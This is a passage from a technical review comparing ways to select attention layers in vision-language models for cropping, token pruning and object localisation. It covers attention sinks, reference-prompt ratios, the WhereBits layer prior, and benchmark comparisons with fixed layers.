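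If each layer in the four-token example had only one head, VAQ would score layers B and C at 0.3 and 0.5 for question 1, and at 0.6 and 0.1 for question 2. It would choose the same layers as QCTS.

LASER then averages the increases *c* over the top heads of the chosen layer. It uses the resulting map to place a crop half the size of the image, but at least 224 × 224 pixels, because much smaller inputs degrade the image encoder's output. Unlike ViCrop, which also supplies the original image, LASER supplies only the crop, so the model cannot see the relevant object if the crop misses it.

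For harder questions, LASER uses the map a second time. It masks the highest-scoring patches in the original image and makes the same crop from the masked version. The model then processes both crops and gives every possible next token a score, or logit, for each. With *z⁺* for the normal crop and *z⁻* for the masked one, the adjusted score is

$$s = z^{+} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

and Zhu and colleagues set *α* to 1. Suppose that the logit of "red" is 5 for the normal crop and 2 for the masked one, while "blue" has 5.5 and 5.4. The model would ordinarily favour "blue". The adjusted scores are 8 for "red" and 5.6 for "blue", so "red" wins, because its support depends on the masked region. "Blue" was probably a guess from language habits.

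A poor choice of layer can therefore put the crop in the wrong place. It can also mask patches unrelated to the question, so that the adjustment favors the wrong words.

### How the comparisons differ

| | ViCrop | QCTS | VAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | "Write a general description of the image." | "What is shown in this image?" | Same prompt without the question |
| Text position | Token that opens the answer | Average over all question tokens | End of the prompt |
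| Heads | Average first, then compare | Average first, then compare | Compare each head, then average the top few |
| Measure of change | Ratio for each patch | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Length of the vector of increases |
| Layer | One per model | Largest divergence for each question | Largest score for each question |
| Map | Ratio | Plain attention | Increases |

A generic reference prompt probably directs attention to the main objects in the picture. If the question is about one of those objects, even a good layer may change little between the two prompts, and a small accidental change in another layer could determine which layer is chosen. Removing the question makes this less likely, but the comparison then also includes changes that would occur with any question. The wording of the reference prompt can matter too. In three of the models that Fu and colleagues tested with their own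 method, asking for a short caption instead of a general description lowered pointing accuracy by 0.018 to 0.191.

Both choices of text position also have drawbacks. Averaging over the question gives "what" and "the" as much influence as "boat", while reading only the end of the prompt makes the result depend on one position. Fu and colleagues found that reading the instruction's tokens instead of the last prompt token raised pointing accuracy by 0.15 on V* Bench, where the objects are very small, but lowered it by 0.05 on COCO.

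Averaging over heads before the comparison can hide a response. Suppose the question makes one head move its attention from token 1 to token 2 and another head do the reverse. The average stays the same, so QCTS would register no change, while VAQ would give both heads a high score. However, VAQ relies on a few extreme values, so a few erratic heads can determine which layer is selected.

QCTS also differs in rescaling every map to add up to 1, which removes any change in the total attention on the image. Fu and colleagues applied VAQ to raw weights in their main comparison. With raw weights, a layer can score highly because the question increases attention on the whole image, even if no region gains relative to the others.

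Some methods use a comparison without choosing one layer per question. According to Fu and colleagues, CARVE averages its ratios over a fixed band, layers 20 to 25. PriorTR, a pruning method, works at layer 2 and takes its baseline from the separator token after the image, so it needs no second prompt. ARA adapts to the question but combines ratio maps from several layers, according to each map's peak and spread.

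### What the second prompt costs

Running a second prompt roughly doubles the time needed to make a map. On one GPU, Fu and colleagues measured 194 milliseconds for a single run of Qwen3-VL-8B that returns its attention, and 400 milliseconds for ViCrop's two runs. The arithmetic afterwards took less than 4 milliseconds even for their own method, which weighs every head at every layer. Choosing the layer for each question therefore adds almost no time to a method that already runs two prompts in full.

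Using a fixed layer can also reduce computation, because both runs can stop once they reach it. Reading layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5, counting from layer 0, requires only the first 15 of its 32 layers, whereas QCTS and VAQ require all 32.

In principle, the second run could take much less computation than the first, because a program could store and reuse what the model computes for the visual tokens, which doesn't depend on the question. The measured doubling suggests that Fu and colleagues ran both prompts from scratch.

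Sun and colleagues need both prompts only to prepare the training data, so their users never run the second one. For ViCrop on LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues report an overhead of 1.16 seconds per question on a GPU, about the time the model needs to generate seven answer tokens.

On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 took 656 milliseconds without cropping, 827 with ViCrop and 874 with LASER. Zhu and colleagues ran LASER's separate passes at the same time on two GPUs, with twice the memory, so total computation increased by more than the running time did.

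### Comparing layers with each other

Some selectors use only one prompt and compare layers within a single run. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* that the same irrelevant image regions receive high attention across many layers of LLaVA-1.5. They reasoned that subtracting one layer's attention map from another's would remove these regions and leave the places where attention grows as the model processes the question.

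Their later layer is fixed (layer 28 in their formula), and they choose the earlier one for each input. It is the layer whose attention map *P* has the largest Hellinger distance from the later map *Q*:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_n\left(\sqrt{p_n}-\sqrt{q_n}\right)^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no overlap. Song and colleagues subtract the earlier map from the later one, cut out the image regions with the largest increases, and give them to the model with the original image.

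The layer that supplies the useful attention is the same for every input. Only the baseline layer can vary, and it varied little. When every layer was a candidate, the rule chose layer 2 as the baseline for most inputs, including over 86% of those in DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. The early layers presumably differ from the late ones in much the same way whatever the question. Without a second prompt, the rule can't separate these general differences from a response to the question.

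Song and colleagues got their best results when they chose only among certain "fusion layers". They found these by zeroing the hidden states of the visual tokens at one layer at a time and looking for the layers where accuracy collapsed. This requires questions with known answers for each model, so their best version also needs calibration.

Song, Li and Yu (2026), in *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, apply a similar idea to the model's answer. Their method, DualPD, also uses the Hellinger distance between attention maps to choose a "basic layer" for each input. They describe this in their overview as the layer whose map differs most from the last layer's, but their formula compares neighbouring layers.

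DualPD then computes provisional logits from the basic layer and subtracts them from the final ones, which favours words that gain support between the two layers. DualPD also reduces the influence of heads with low attention. It needs only one run of the model, with no crop and no reference prompt. DoLA, an earlier method for text models, contrasts logits in the same way but chooses the layer by how much the logits differ. Song, Li and Yu used attention instead because they wanted a rule that is sensitive to the image. However, some fixed basic layers gave slightly higher accuracy on certain datasets.

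## What a two-prompt comparison measures

QCTS and VAQ both choose the layer where attention changes most, which may not be the layer that locates the right object. Fu and colleagues' method, WhereBits, identifies which part of the change concerns location and uses it to estimate, without labelled boxes, how useful each layer is. They tested it on eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

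### How much sinks distort plain attention

Comparing two prompts is useful mainly because attention sinks make the attention map from a single prompt unreliable. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention averaged over all layers and heads peaks at the top-left patch for 89% of the COCO questions. It peaks on the object for only 9.7% of them, while a randomly chosen patch would fall on the object 19.3% of the time.

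Attention sinks are few, and they are stronger in some layers than in others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on V* Bench. At the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B with the strongest sinks, about four of the 3,300 visual tokens held 66% of the attention on the image. The sinks in this model appear around the middle of the network and last almost to the end. Plain attention locates objects best at mid-depth and fails completely once the sinks hold most of the attention.

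The later layers still contain information about location. When the researchers removed the sinks, the brightest patch fell on the target in 45% of the images, up from 0%, averaged over the upper half of the layers. Sinks may therefore cause part of the mid-depth peak in plain attention maps, and the best layer can depend on whether a method removes sinks.

### Why a ratio can cancel a sink

For one head, let *a*(*n*) be the attention weight that the last prompt token places on visual token *n*. These weights add up to *m*, the head's total attention on the image. Dividing by *m* gives *P*(*n*) = *a*(*n*)/*m*, the share of the image attention that goes to token *n*. With *t* for the question and *g* for the generic prompt, Fu and colleagues give each visual token the score

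$$d(n) = \log_2\frac{P^{t}(n)}{P^{g}(n)}$$

A score of 1 bit means that the token's share doubles when the question replaces the generic prompt.

The attention logit *s*(*n*) is the number that goes into the softmax, *q · k*/√*d*. Suppose that a sink's logit contains an extra amount *b*(*n*) which is the same under both prompts. This extra amount can't change how *d* ranks the visual tokens within a head. The proof has three steps:

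1. The softmax makes *a*(*n*) proportional to *e*<sup>*s*(*n*)</sup>. Dividing by *m* removes the influence of the text tokens, so *P*(*n*) is *e*<sup>*s*(*n*)</sup> divided by the sum of the same expression over the visual tokens.
2. Taking logarithms gives *d*(*n*) = (*s*<sup>*t*</sup>(*n*) − *s*<sup>*g*</sup>(*n*))/ln 2 + *C*. The constant *C* comes from the two sums and is the same for every visual token.
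3. If both logits contain *b*(*n*), it disappears from the difference. It can still change *C*, but that raises or lowers all scores equally and leaves their order alone.

In an invented example, an image has three visual tokens, and the question is about the cup. The attention sink multiplies the corner token's *e*<sup>*s*</sup> by 100 under both prompts.

| | Corner | Cup | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
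| *e*<sup>*s*</sup> under the generic prompt, no sink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *e*<sup>*s*</sup> under the question, no sink | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Score *d*, no sink | −1.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Attention share under the question, with sink | 94.3% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Score *d*, with sink | −0.06 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The sink takes nearly all the attention, but the cup still has the highest score. Every score rises by the same 1.17 bits.

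### Do real sinks behave this way?

The image comes before the text, so each visual token has the same key under both prompts, but the last prompt token has a different query. The offset is the same only if both queries respond equally to whatever makes a visual token a sink.

There is good evidence that sinks come from a particular component of the key. In text models, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key acts as a bias that absorbs spare attention. Zhang, Martin and colleagues subtracted the average image key from the keys of visual sinks and the text sink, and found that the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The similarity in direction separated sinks from other visual tokens almost perfectly in all seven of their models with strong sinks. In four of these models, they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's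 key, and those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the image attention.

They also replaced the V* questions with a generic prompt, and the set of sinks in the late layers hardly changed. Of the tokens that were sinks under either prompt, 73% to 92% were sinks under both. But a token that is a sink under both prompts can still be a much stronger sink under one of them.

Fu and colleagues measured the strength directly, defining sinks as the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention under the generic prompt. The table gives medians over COCO questions, in bits relative to the median visual token.

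| Model | Sink attention, generic prompt | Sink attention, question | Score *d* of sinks | Score *d* of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 5.3 | 5.2 | −0.12 | 2.67 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 7.3 | 0.7 | −6.26 | 5.26 |
| InternVL3-1B | 6.1 | 5.5 | −0.43 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.5 | 2.4 | −2.05 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.9 | 2.5 | −1.90 | 3.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.3 | 5.0 | −0.28 | 3.73 |

An advantage of 5 bits means 32 times as much attention. The offset is nearly equal under the two prompts in SmolVLM-256M, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the two Qwen models the question weakens the sinks considerably, and in SmolVLM-500M it almost removes them. The assumption of an equal offset is therefore wrong for SmolVLM-500M, but the error is harmless because it moves the sinks further down the ranking.

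Sinks chosen for their high attention under the generic prompt are more likely to lose attention when the prompt changes to the question. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with sinks found on a plain gray image. These sinks scored between −5.78 and 0.15 on COCO, still well below the targets.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof covers the ranking within one head, or a sum over heads with fixed weights. ViCrop and CARVE instead average the heads before taking the ratio. A head that attends strongly to a token counts for more in that token's average, so a sink in one head can change the ranking. The practical loss is small. When Fu and colleagues averaged the heads first in their own method, pointing accuracy fell by 0.012 on COCO and 0.002 on RefCOCO.

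Methods that keep the attention weight in the score lose much more. For a map that multiplies *d* by *P*, 59% to 99% of the misses on COCO landed on a sink, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 18% for WhereBits. Subtracting one map from the other also leaves large differences at tokens that receive a lot of attention. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CARVE, found that division improved accuracy on TextVQA by 9.33% relative to the unmodified model, while subtraction improved it by 4.53%.

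Ge and colleagues justify the division by assuming that attention is the product of an image factor and a question factor, and that the question factor is nearly uniform under a generic prompt. As evidence, they report that attention under the generic prompt is close to uniform, with a divergence of 0.147 versus 0.812 under real questions. That result is awkward for their argument, because dividing by a nearly uniform map would change very little. It also doesn't fit the strong attention sinks that Fu and colleagues measured under the same prompt, although the two groups mostly used different models.

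The guarantee also doesn't cover weights that a method computes from attention. In the cup example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two attention distributions is 0.21 bits without the sink and 0.04 bits with it. A head weight based on this divergence would fall by a factor of five even though the ranking stays the same. WhereBits uses such weights, so the theorem doesn't fully cover it.

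The theorem also does not apply to a crop rule that sums only the positive scores. The table in the example scores −0.22 without the sink and 0.94 with it, so it would count towards the crop only when the sink is included.

Finally, cancelling a sink is safe only if the model doesn't use it. In most of the models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied, removing the sinks barely changed the answers. Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question can't reach the text sink at the start. A few image tokens act as sinks instead and supply most of the attention output in those layers, so a map without them would leave out something the model uses.

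### "Whether to look" and "where to look"

A question can change both how much total attention a head gives the image and how the head spreads that attention over it. Fu and colleagues call these effects "whether to look" and "where to look", and only the second concerns location.

To separate them, they treat all the text tokens as a single outcome. The head's attention is then a distribution with one entry *m P*(*n*) for each visual token and one entry 1 − *m* for the text. The divergence between the two prompts is

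$$\sum_n m^{t}P^{t}(n)\log_2\frac{m^{t}P^{t}(n)}{m^{g}P^{g}(n)} + (1-m^{t})\log_2\frac{1-m^{t}}{1-m^{g}}$$

The logarithm in the first sum splits into log₂(*m*<sup>*t*</sup>/*m*<sup>*g*</sup>) and log₂(*P*<sup>*t*</sup>/*P*<sup>*g*</sup>). Since the shares *P*<sup>*t*</sup>(*n*) add up to 1, the divergence becomes

$$\underbrace{m^{t}\log_2\frac{m^{t}}{m^{g}} + (1-m^{t})\log_2\frac{1-m^{t}}{1-m^{g}}}_{\text{whether to look}} + \underbrace{m^{t}\sum_n P^{t}(n)\log_2\frac{P^{t}(n)}{P^{g}(n)}}_{\text{where to look}}$$

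The split is exact. In the following hypothetical example, three heads attend to an image with four visual tokens, and under the generic prompt each head spreads its image attention evenly across them.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on the image, generic prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total on the image, question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shares under the question | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
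| Whether to look | 0.74 bits | 0 | 0.74 bits |
| Where to look | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Total | 0.74 bits | 0.32 bits | 1.06 bits |

Head 1 responds more than twice as strongly as head 2, but its map is flat. Selecting the head with the largest total response would therefore favor head 1 over head 2, which singles out one token. QCTS avoids this by rescaling the maps. VAQ on raw weights would score the two heads almost equally, at 0.20 and 0.23.

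A large "where to look" term doesn't prove that attention has moved to the right place either. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that more constrained wordings of a question reduced the total attention on the image and moved attention from the relevant region to unrelated ones. That would produce a positive "where to look" term even though the attention map got worse. Only experiments can therefore show whether the term helps to find good layers.

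### What the reference prompt adds to the score

Averaging over many questions removes some of the accidents of a single one, but the average still has two components. For one image, let *T* be a random question and *K* a visual token drawn from the shares *P*<sup>*T*</sup>. Let *P̄* be the average of these shares over all questions. Inserting *P̄* into the logarithm and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^{T}\,\|\,P^{g})\right] = I(T;K) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{P}\,\|\,P^{g})$$

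The mutual information *I*(*T*; *K*) measures how much one learns about which question was asked by seeing where the attention goes. The other term measures the mismatch between the average question and the generic prompt. Fu and colleagues show that the same split holds when each question is weighted by the head's total attention on the image.

Suppose that there are two equally likely questions about an image with two visual tokens:

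| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shares under the generic prompt | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shares under question 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Shares under question 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Average divergence | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Information about the question | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Mismatch with the generic prompt | 0 | 0.28 bits |

A comparison with a generic prompt gives the layers the same score, even though attention in layer Y is the same for both questions. Comparing several real questions about the same image, as in the GQA pairs, would distinguish the layers, but each image would then need several questions.

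Fu and colleagues remove part of the mismatch with a gray image. Even when there is nothing to find, two prompts can distribute attention differently, for example because one is longer. They run both prompts on a uniform gray image, compute the "where to look" bits *B* again, and subtract them. The weight of head *h* at layer ℓ is

$$w_{\ell h} = \max\left(0,\; B_{\ell h}^{\text{image}} - B_{\ell h}^{\text{gray}}\right)$$

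If attention in layer Y shifts the same way on a gray image, the layer's corrected score is zero. A mismatch that depends on what the image shows would remain.

Correcting the token scores themselves in the same way, by subtracting the gray image's scores, lowered pointing accuracy by 0.059 on COCO and 0.084 on RefCOCO. In theory, the subtraction would leave only the response to content if a prompt added the same position-dependent amount to the logits on both images and nothing else varied across the gray image. Because accuracy fell, Fu and colleagues use the gray image only for weights, and they call the correction a heuristic.

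### From bits to a layer prior

WhereBits combines all layers, using a layer prior, which is a set of weights estimated once per model and then kept for every input. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take 385 COCO questions with their images, without using the boxes.
2. For each layer, add up the head weights *w* and average the sums over the questions. Call the result *B̄*<sub>ℓ</sub>.
3. Raise each layer's result to the fourth power and divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

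$$\pi_\ell = \frac{\bar{B}_\ell^{4}}{\sum_j \bar{B}_j^{4}}$$

The fourth power concentrates the weight on the strongest layers. Three layers with results of 2, 3 and 4 bits would get weights of 0.05, 0.23 and 0.73. Without the fourth power, the weights would be 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44.

For a new question, WhereBits averages the token scores *d* over the heads of each layer, using head weights specific to that question. It then adds up the resulting layer maps using layer weights *π*, which are the same for every question.

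Fu and colleagues call the method label-free because applying it to a new model requires no bounding boxes. But they chose the exponent, the generic prompt and the gray level using labelled COCO data from five models, and then kept these choices fixed.

As a check, the layer scores were compared with each layer's pointing accuracy on other images. The rank correlation across layers was between 0.68 and 0.92 in the 12 combinations of six models with COCO and RefCOCO, so layers with more corrected bits usually locate objects better. However, a high correlation can partly come from early layers that are poor on both measures, and it doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring layer is the most accurate. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and SmolVLM-500M, the top-scoring layers are 14 and 20 respectively, the same layers chosen using labelled boxes.

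The full method had an average pointing accuracy of 0.723 on COCO and 0.674 on RefCOCO. The table shows how much the accuracy changed when Fu and colleagues altered one part of the method.

| Change to WhereBits | COCO | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Use "whether to look" bits instead, for heads and layers | −0.108 | −0.047 |
| Use the total of both kinds of bits | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Give all layers equal weight | −0.068 | −0.097 |
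| Weight layers by total attention on the image | −0.255 | −0.188 |
| Leave the gray correction out of the layer weights | −0.053 | −0.085 |
| Leave out the fourth power | −0.014 | −0.023 |
| Give all heads in a layer equal weight | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Use one layer chosen with labelled boxes | +0.019 | +0.004 |

The amount of attention on the image is a very poor guide to which layers of a model locate objects. It gives layer 0 the highest weight in five of the six models. How attention moves within the image is a much better guide, and works nearly as well as choosing a layer with labels.

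Some of these averages depend heavily on one model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which fell from 0.908 to 0.517, accounts for more than half of the COCO loss from "whether to look" bits. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better with them. Using the total of the "whether" and "where" bits made little difference outside LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the importance of the distinction varies widely between models.

The benefit of the gray correction for the layer weights comes almost entirely from InternVL3-1B. Without the correction, layer 0 gets the highest score in that model, and pointing accuracy on COCO falls from 0.463 to 0.153. In the other five models, removing the correction changes accuracy by less than 0.01.

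The prior needs very little data. For every model, using ten random COCO questions gave pointing accuracy on COCO within 0.011 of the result with all 385. With a single question, the average drop in accuracy was at most 0.06. One question's layer scores are a fairly good guide to which layers will work for other questions, even if the highest-scoring layer differs between them.

### When the strongest response is in the wrong layers

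Even with the gray correction, the prior works poorly for InternVL3-1B on COCO. It gives most weight to layers 20, 22 and 23, in the later of the model's two localising ranges, which suits RefCOCO but not COCO. On COCO, WhereBits reaches 0.463, which is 0.115 below the best single layer of the same map. In the other 11 combinations of model and dataset, the prior comes within 0.031 of the best layer. At the layer with the highest weight, 27% of the COCO peaks fall on the image border, compared with 4% on RefCOCO. The questions do change attention in this layer, but on COCO they often shift it to the wrong place.

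The choice of calibration questions can also make the method less accurate. Fu and colleagues estimated the prior from V* questions instead and tested it on COCO. SmolVLM-500M dropped to an accuracy of 0.455, compared with 0.718 under the COCO prior, and InternVL3-1B dropped to 0.267, compared with 0.463. The three larger models each lost less than 0.03. The V* questions are multiple-choice and concern very small objects, so either feature could explain the drops. The two models with large drops are also the ones that can hardly find these objects. Their attention still changes with the question, but much of that change probably has little to do with the object's location.

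On RefCOCO, a prior calibrated on RefCOCO questions gave lower accuracy than the COCO prior in all six models, although the difference was statistically significant in only two. For this method, calibration questions that produce a clear response to a named object seem to matter more than data that matches the intended use.

If the reference prompt already draws attention to the object in the question, less of the question's effect remains in the ratio. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the reference prompt that did the most harm was a request for a short caption. Under that prompt, the object received 0.72 times the attention that its area would get if attention were uniform, compared with 0.48 times under the original generic prompt. Large objects have a similar problem even with the original prompt. On COCO, the generic prompt gives the largest third of the objects about half as much attention as the question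 does, compared with a tenth as much for the smallest third.

Fu and colleagues suggest comparing the corrected bits under several candidate reference prompts, a check that needs no labels. The caption prompt gave the fewest bits in all three models they tried. Across ten combinations of prompt and model, the change in bits had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the change in accuracy. The check can still fail. With the prompt "Describe this image." in SmolVLM-500M, the bits rose by 5% but accuracy fell by 0.031.

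## Direct comparisons: per-question selection against fixed layers

The evidence is divided on whether choosing a layer for each question works better than using one good choice for all of them. QCTS and VAQ both beat a fixed layer in the papers that proposed them, but Fu and colleagues got equal or better results from layer weights that stay the same for every question. All of these experiments used small open models.

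### QCTS on the GQA pairs

Sun and colleagues tested QCTS on the 1,000 GQA questions for which they already knew the oracle layer. QCTS chose the oracle layer for 47.8% of them, compared with 22.8% for layer 14, the best fixed choice. The layer it chose was among the best three for 69.8% of the questions and among the best five for 79.8%. The average ROI-NSS was 2.421, which closes 54% of the gap between layer 14 and the oracle. Coverage of the target rose to 64.1%, closing 57% of the gap.

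This is the strongest direct evidence for per-question selection, because only the layer varies, while the questions, kind of map and scoring stay the same. The 47.8% is based on 1,000 questions, so its sampling error is under two points. The comparison also slightly favours layer 14, because the researchers used the labels to pick it, whereas QCTS doesn't use any labels.

QCTS improves on layer 14 by picking the oracle layer more often, but its misses are no closer than layer 14's. Its average distance from the oracle layer is 3.3 layers, including the 47.8% of questions where the distance is zero. When QCTS misses, the average is 6.3 layers, compared with 6.0 when layer 14 misses.

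### From better maps to better pruning

The gain was smaller when Sun and colleagues used the maps for pruning. They kept the 11.1% of visual tokens with the highest attention, measured either at one fixed layer or at the layer QCTS chose for each question. With QCTS, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.26% of its unpruned performance and LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 98.70%, averaged over six benchmark scores. These results are 0.75 and 0.99 points above those with the best fixed layer, so QCTS avoided about a fifth of the loss from fixed-layer pruning in the first model and about two fifths in the second.

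However, the fixed layer had to serve all six benchmarks, and the best layer differs between benchmarks. Some of QCTS's lead could come just from adapting to the benchmark, which a separate sweep for each benchmark would also do.

We can roughly estimate this effect from the experiment with training targets. When QCTS chose the targets for the MAP predictor, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.4% of its performance with 64 visual tokens, compared with 96.6% for the best fixed layer, layer 11. But if we take whichever of layers 11, 14 and 24 did best on each benchmark, the average is 97.2%, and QCTS's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to about 0.2. The 97.2% is probably a little too high, because we chose the layers after seeing the test scores. Still, much of the 0.8 points may come from differences between benchmarks, not between questions within one. QCTS does have a practical advantage, since a single predictor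 works for all the benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues also tried averaging the attention of the *n* layers with the largest divergence for each question:

| Training target | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Best fixed layer | 96.6% |
| QCTS, one layer | **97.4%** |
| QCTS, top 2 layers averaged | 96.7% |
| QCTS, top 4 layers averaged | 96.9% |
| QCTS, top 8 layers averaged | 96.9% |
| QCTS, top 16 layers averaged | 96.3% |

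Averaging attention across layers didn't help. These averages weight every chosen layer equally and use plain attention, so they include each layer's attention sinks. The scores have no error bars, and the slight rise from two layers to four suggests differences of 0.2 points may mean little.

The fixed-layer baseline doesn't seem unusually weak. LearnPruner, an earlier pruning method that uses attention from a predefined middle layer, also averages 96.6% on these six scores when it keeps 64 tokens. It differs from MAP in other ways, so this is only a rough check.

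### Choosing the layer for a crop

Zhu and colleagues tested VAQ by adding the parts of LASER one at a time. The table shows accuracy on TextVQA, in percent.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 42.82 | 60.42 |
| Crop using layer 14 | 47.28 | 62.54 |
| Crop using the VAQ layer | 49.34 | 64.28 |
| Also adjust the answer with the masked crop | 53.92 | 65.36 |

The second and third rows both use LASER's map of attention increases, so the difference between them, 2.06 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.74 for Qwen-VL, comes from the choice of layer. In LLaVA-1.5, this is less than a fifth of LASER's total gain. The choice of layer may also contribute to the result in the last row, since the same map determines which patches LASER masks. Zhu and colleagues did not test the masking step with layer 14.

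There are two reasons for caution. Zhu and colleagues took layer 14 from earlier work and used it for both models without reporting a sweep of layers for Qwen-VL, so a better fixed layer might reduce the gain on that model. They also sampled answers at temperature 1, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeating the test would give slightly different scores. Both models improved by a similar amount, which is reassuring.

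The layer VAQ chooses also depends on the benchmark. On POPE, where the questions are about whether an object is in the picture, it chose layer 14 for the great majority of questions. It chose deeper layers more often on TextVQA and on A-OKVQA, which includes questions that need outside knowledge or reasoning. If deeper layers are better for complex questions, choosing the layer for each question should give a large benefit on A-OKVQA.

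The step-by-step test covers only TextVQA. On A-OKVQA, the full LASER method beats ViCrop by 4.23 points with LLaVA-1.5 and 2.70 with Qwen-VL, but the two methods differ in their map, crop and answer adjustment as well as in layer selection. These other differences can be enough for a lead, since LASER also beats ViCrop on POPE, where both mostly use layer 14.

### A localisation table that changes the map too

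Zhu and colleagues also compared maps on RefCOCO and two variants of it. They measured the share of a map's total that falls inside the labelled box. On the variant RefCOCO+, the results were as follows:

| Map | Layer | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | Fixed | 24.99% | 24.53% |
| ViCrop's ratio | Fixed | 27.29% | 30.27% |
| LASER's increases | Chosen by VAQ | 38.44% | 34.81% |

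VAQ chose the fixed layer in only 32.55% of cases, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the best maps come from different layers. But the table's last row changes both the map and the layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The measure is biased towards LASER's map. Suppose the box fills a tenth of the image, and the question triples the attention on every patch inside it while leaving the other patches unchanged. The ratio is 3 inside the box and 1 outside, so 25% of the ratio map's total is inside (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9)). LASER's map is zero wherever attention doesn't increase, so 100% of its total is inside. Yet both maps come from the same attention at the same layer and identify the box equally well. Separating the effect of the layer from the effect of the map would require the score of LASER's map at layer 14, which the table doesn't include.

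### Per-question weights against a layer prior

Fu and colleagues made a version of WhereBits that sets the layer weights separately for each question. It keeps the three layers with the most corrected "where to look" bits and weights them in proportion to those bits. The standard version uses the layer prior instead, with the same token scores and head weights. The table gives pointing accuracy on the test questions.

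| Model | COCO, prior | COCO, per question | RefCOCO, prior | RefCOCO, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.537 | 0.534 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.718 | 0.702 | 0.533 | 0.481 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.463 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.874 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.649 | 0.596 |
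| Average | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.627 |

On COCO, the per-question and fixed-layer versions are nearly tied, and the difference is statistically significant only for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On RefCOCO, the per-question version is worse by 0.047 on average, with significant losses for InternVL3-1B and Qwen3-VL-2B. On V* Bench, the per-question version scores slightly higher, 0.214 against 0.210, but the difference is not significant for any model.

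Per-question weights should help most for InternVL3-1B on COCO, where the prior favours the wrong range of layers. Accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.486, which closes only a fifth of the gap to layer 14, the best single layer.

The per-question version's lower RefCOCO average may be due largely to which questions its weights come from, so it doesn't mean that adapting to the question is harmful in itself. The prior comes from COCO questions, while the per-question weights necessarily come from RefCOCO questions. The fixed prior that Fu and colleagues estimated from other RefCOCO questions averages only 0.642, a deficit about two thirds as large as the per-question version's. RefCOCO questions ask where something is, and the layers that respond to them most are apparently less useful for finding it.

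The COCO results suggest that a question's own response contains some useful information about which layers to use. Average pointing accuracy is 0.688 with a prior estimated from one other COCO question, and 0.717 with a prior from ten, the same as with the question's own bits. Measuring the question itself is thus about as useful as measuring ten random ones, although the comparison is approximate because the priors turn bits into layer weights differently. All 385 calibration questions give only 0.723, so improving the weights in this way can add little more on COCO.

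A single layer of the same map, chosen with labelled boxes, averaged 0.741 on COCO and 0.678 on RefCOCO. It beat the per-question version in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all except Qwen3-VL-2B on COCO. Mixing several layers therefore does not fully explain the prior's advantage over per-question weights.

### VAQ with its choice of layer replaced

Fu and colleagues also re-implemented the VAQ rule. Its pointing accuracy is 0.16 to 0.27 lower than that of WhereBits, depending on the dataset. Because the two methods also use different maps, a second test is more informative. It keeps VAQ's map for every layer but replaces the choice of one layer per question with a mixture weighted by the prior. The table shows average pointing accuracy.

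| | COCO | RefCOCO | V* Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAQ, one layer per question | 0.486 | 0.403 | 0.050 |
| VAQ's maps, weighted by the prior | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.199 |
| WhereBits | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.210 |

The fixed weights improved all three results with the same maps, closing about 30% of VAQ's deficit on COCO, 37% on RefCOCO and 93% on V* Bench. The maps account for the rest. Changing the number of heads made little difference on COCO, where accuracy was 0.458 with one head per layer and 0.510 with all of them.

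In this comparison, Fu and colleagues tested the VAQ rule alone, without LASER's crop or its adjustment of the answer. They also used ViCrop's generic prompt as the reference instead of removing the question, which may leave a smaller increase for VAQ to detect. Their test counts every misplaced peak as an error, but LASER's crop covers half the image in each direction and can still include the object when the peak is slightly off.

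### Fixed layers that win on single datasets

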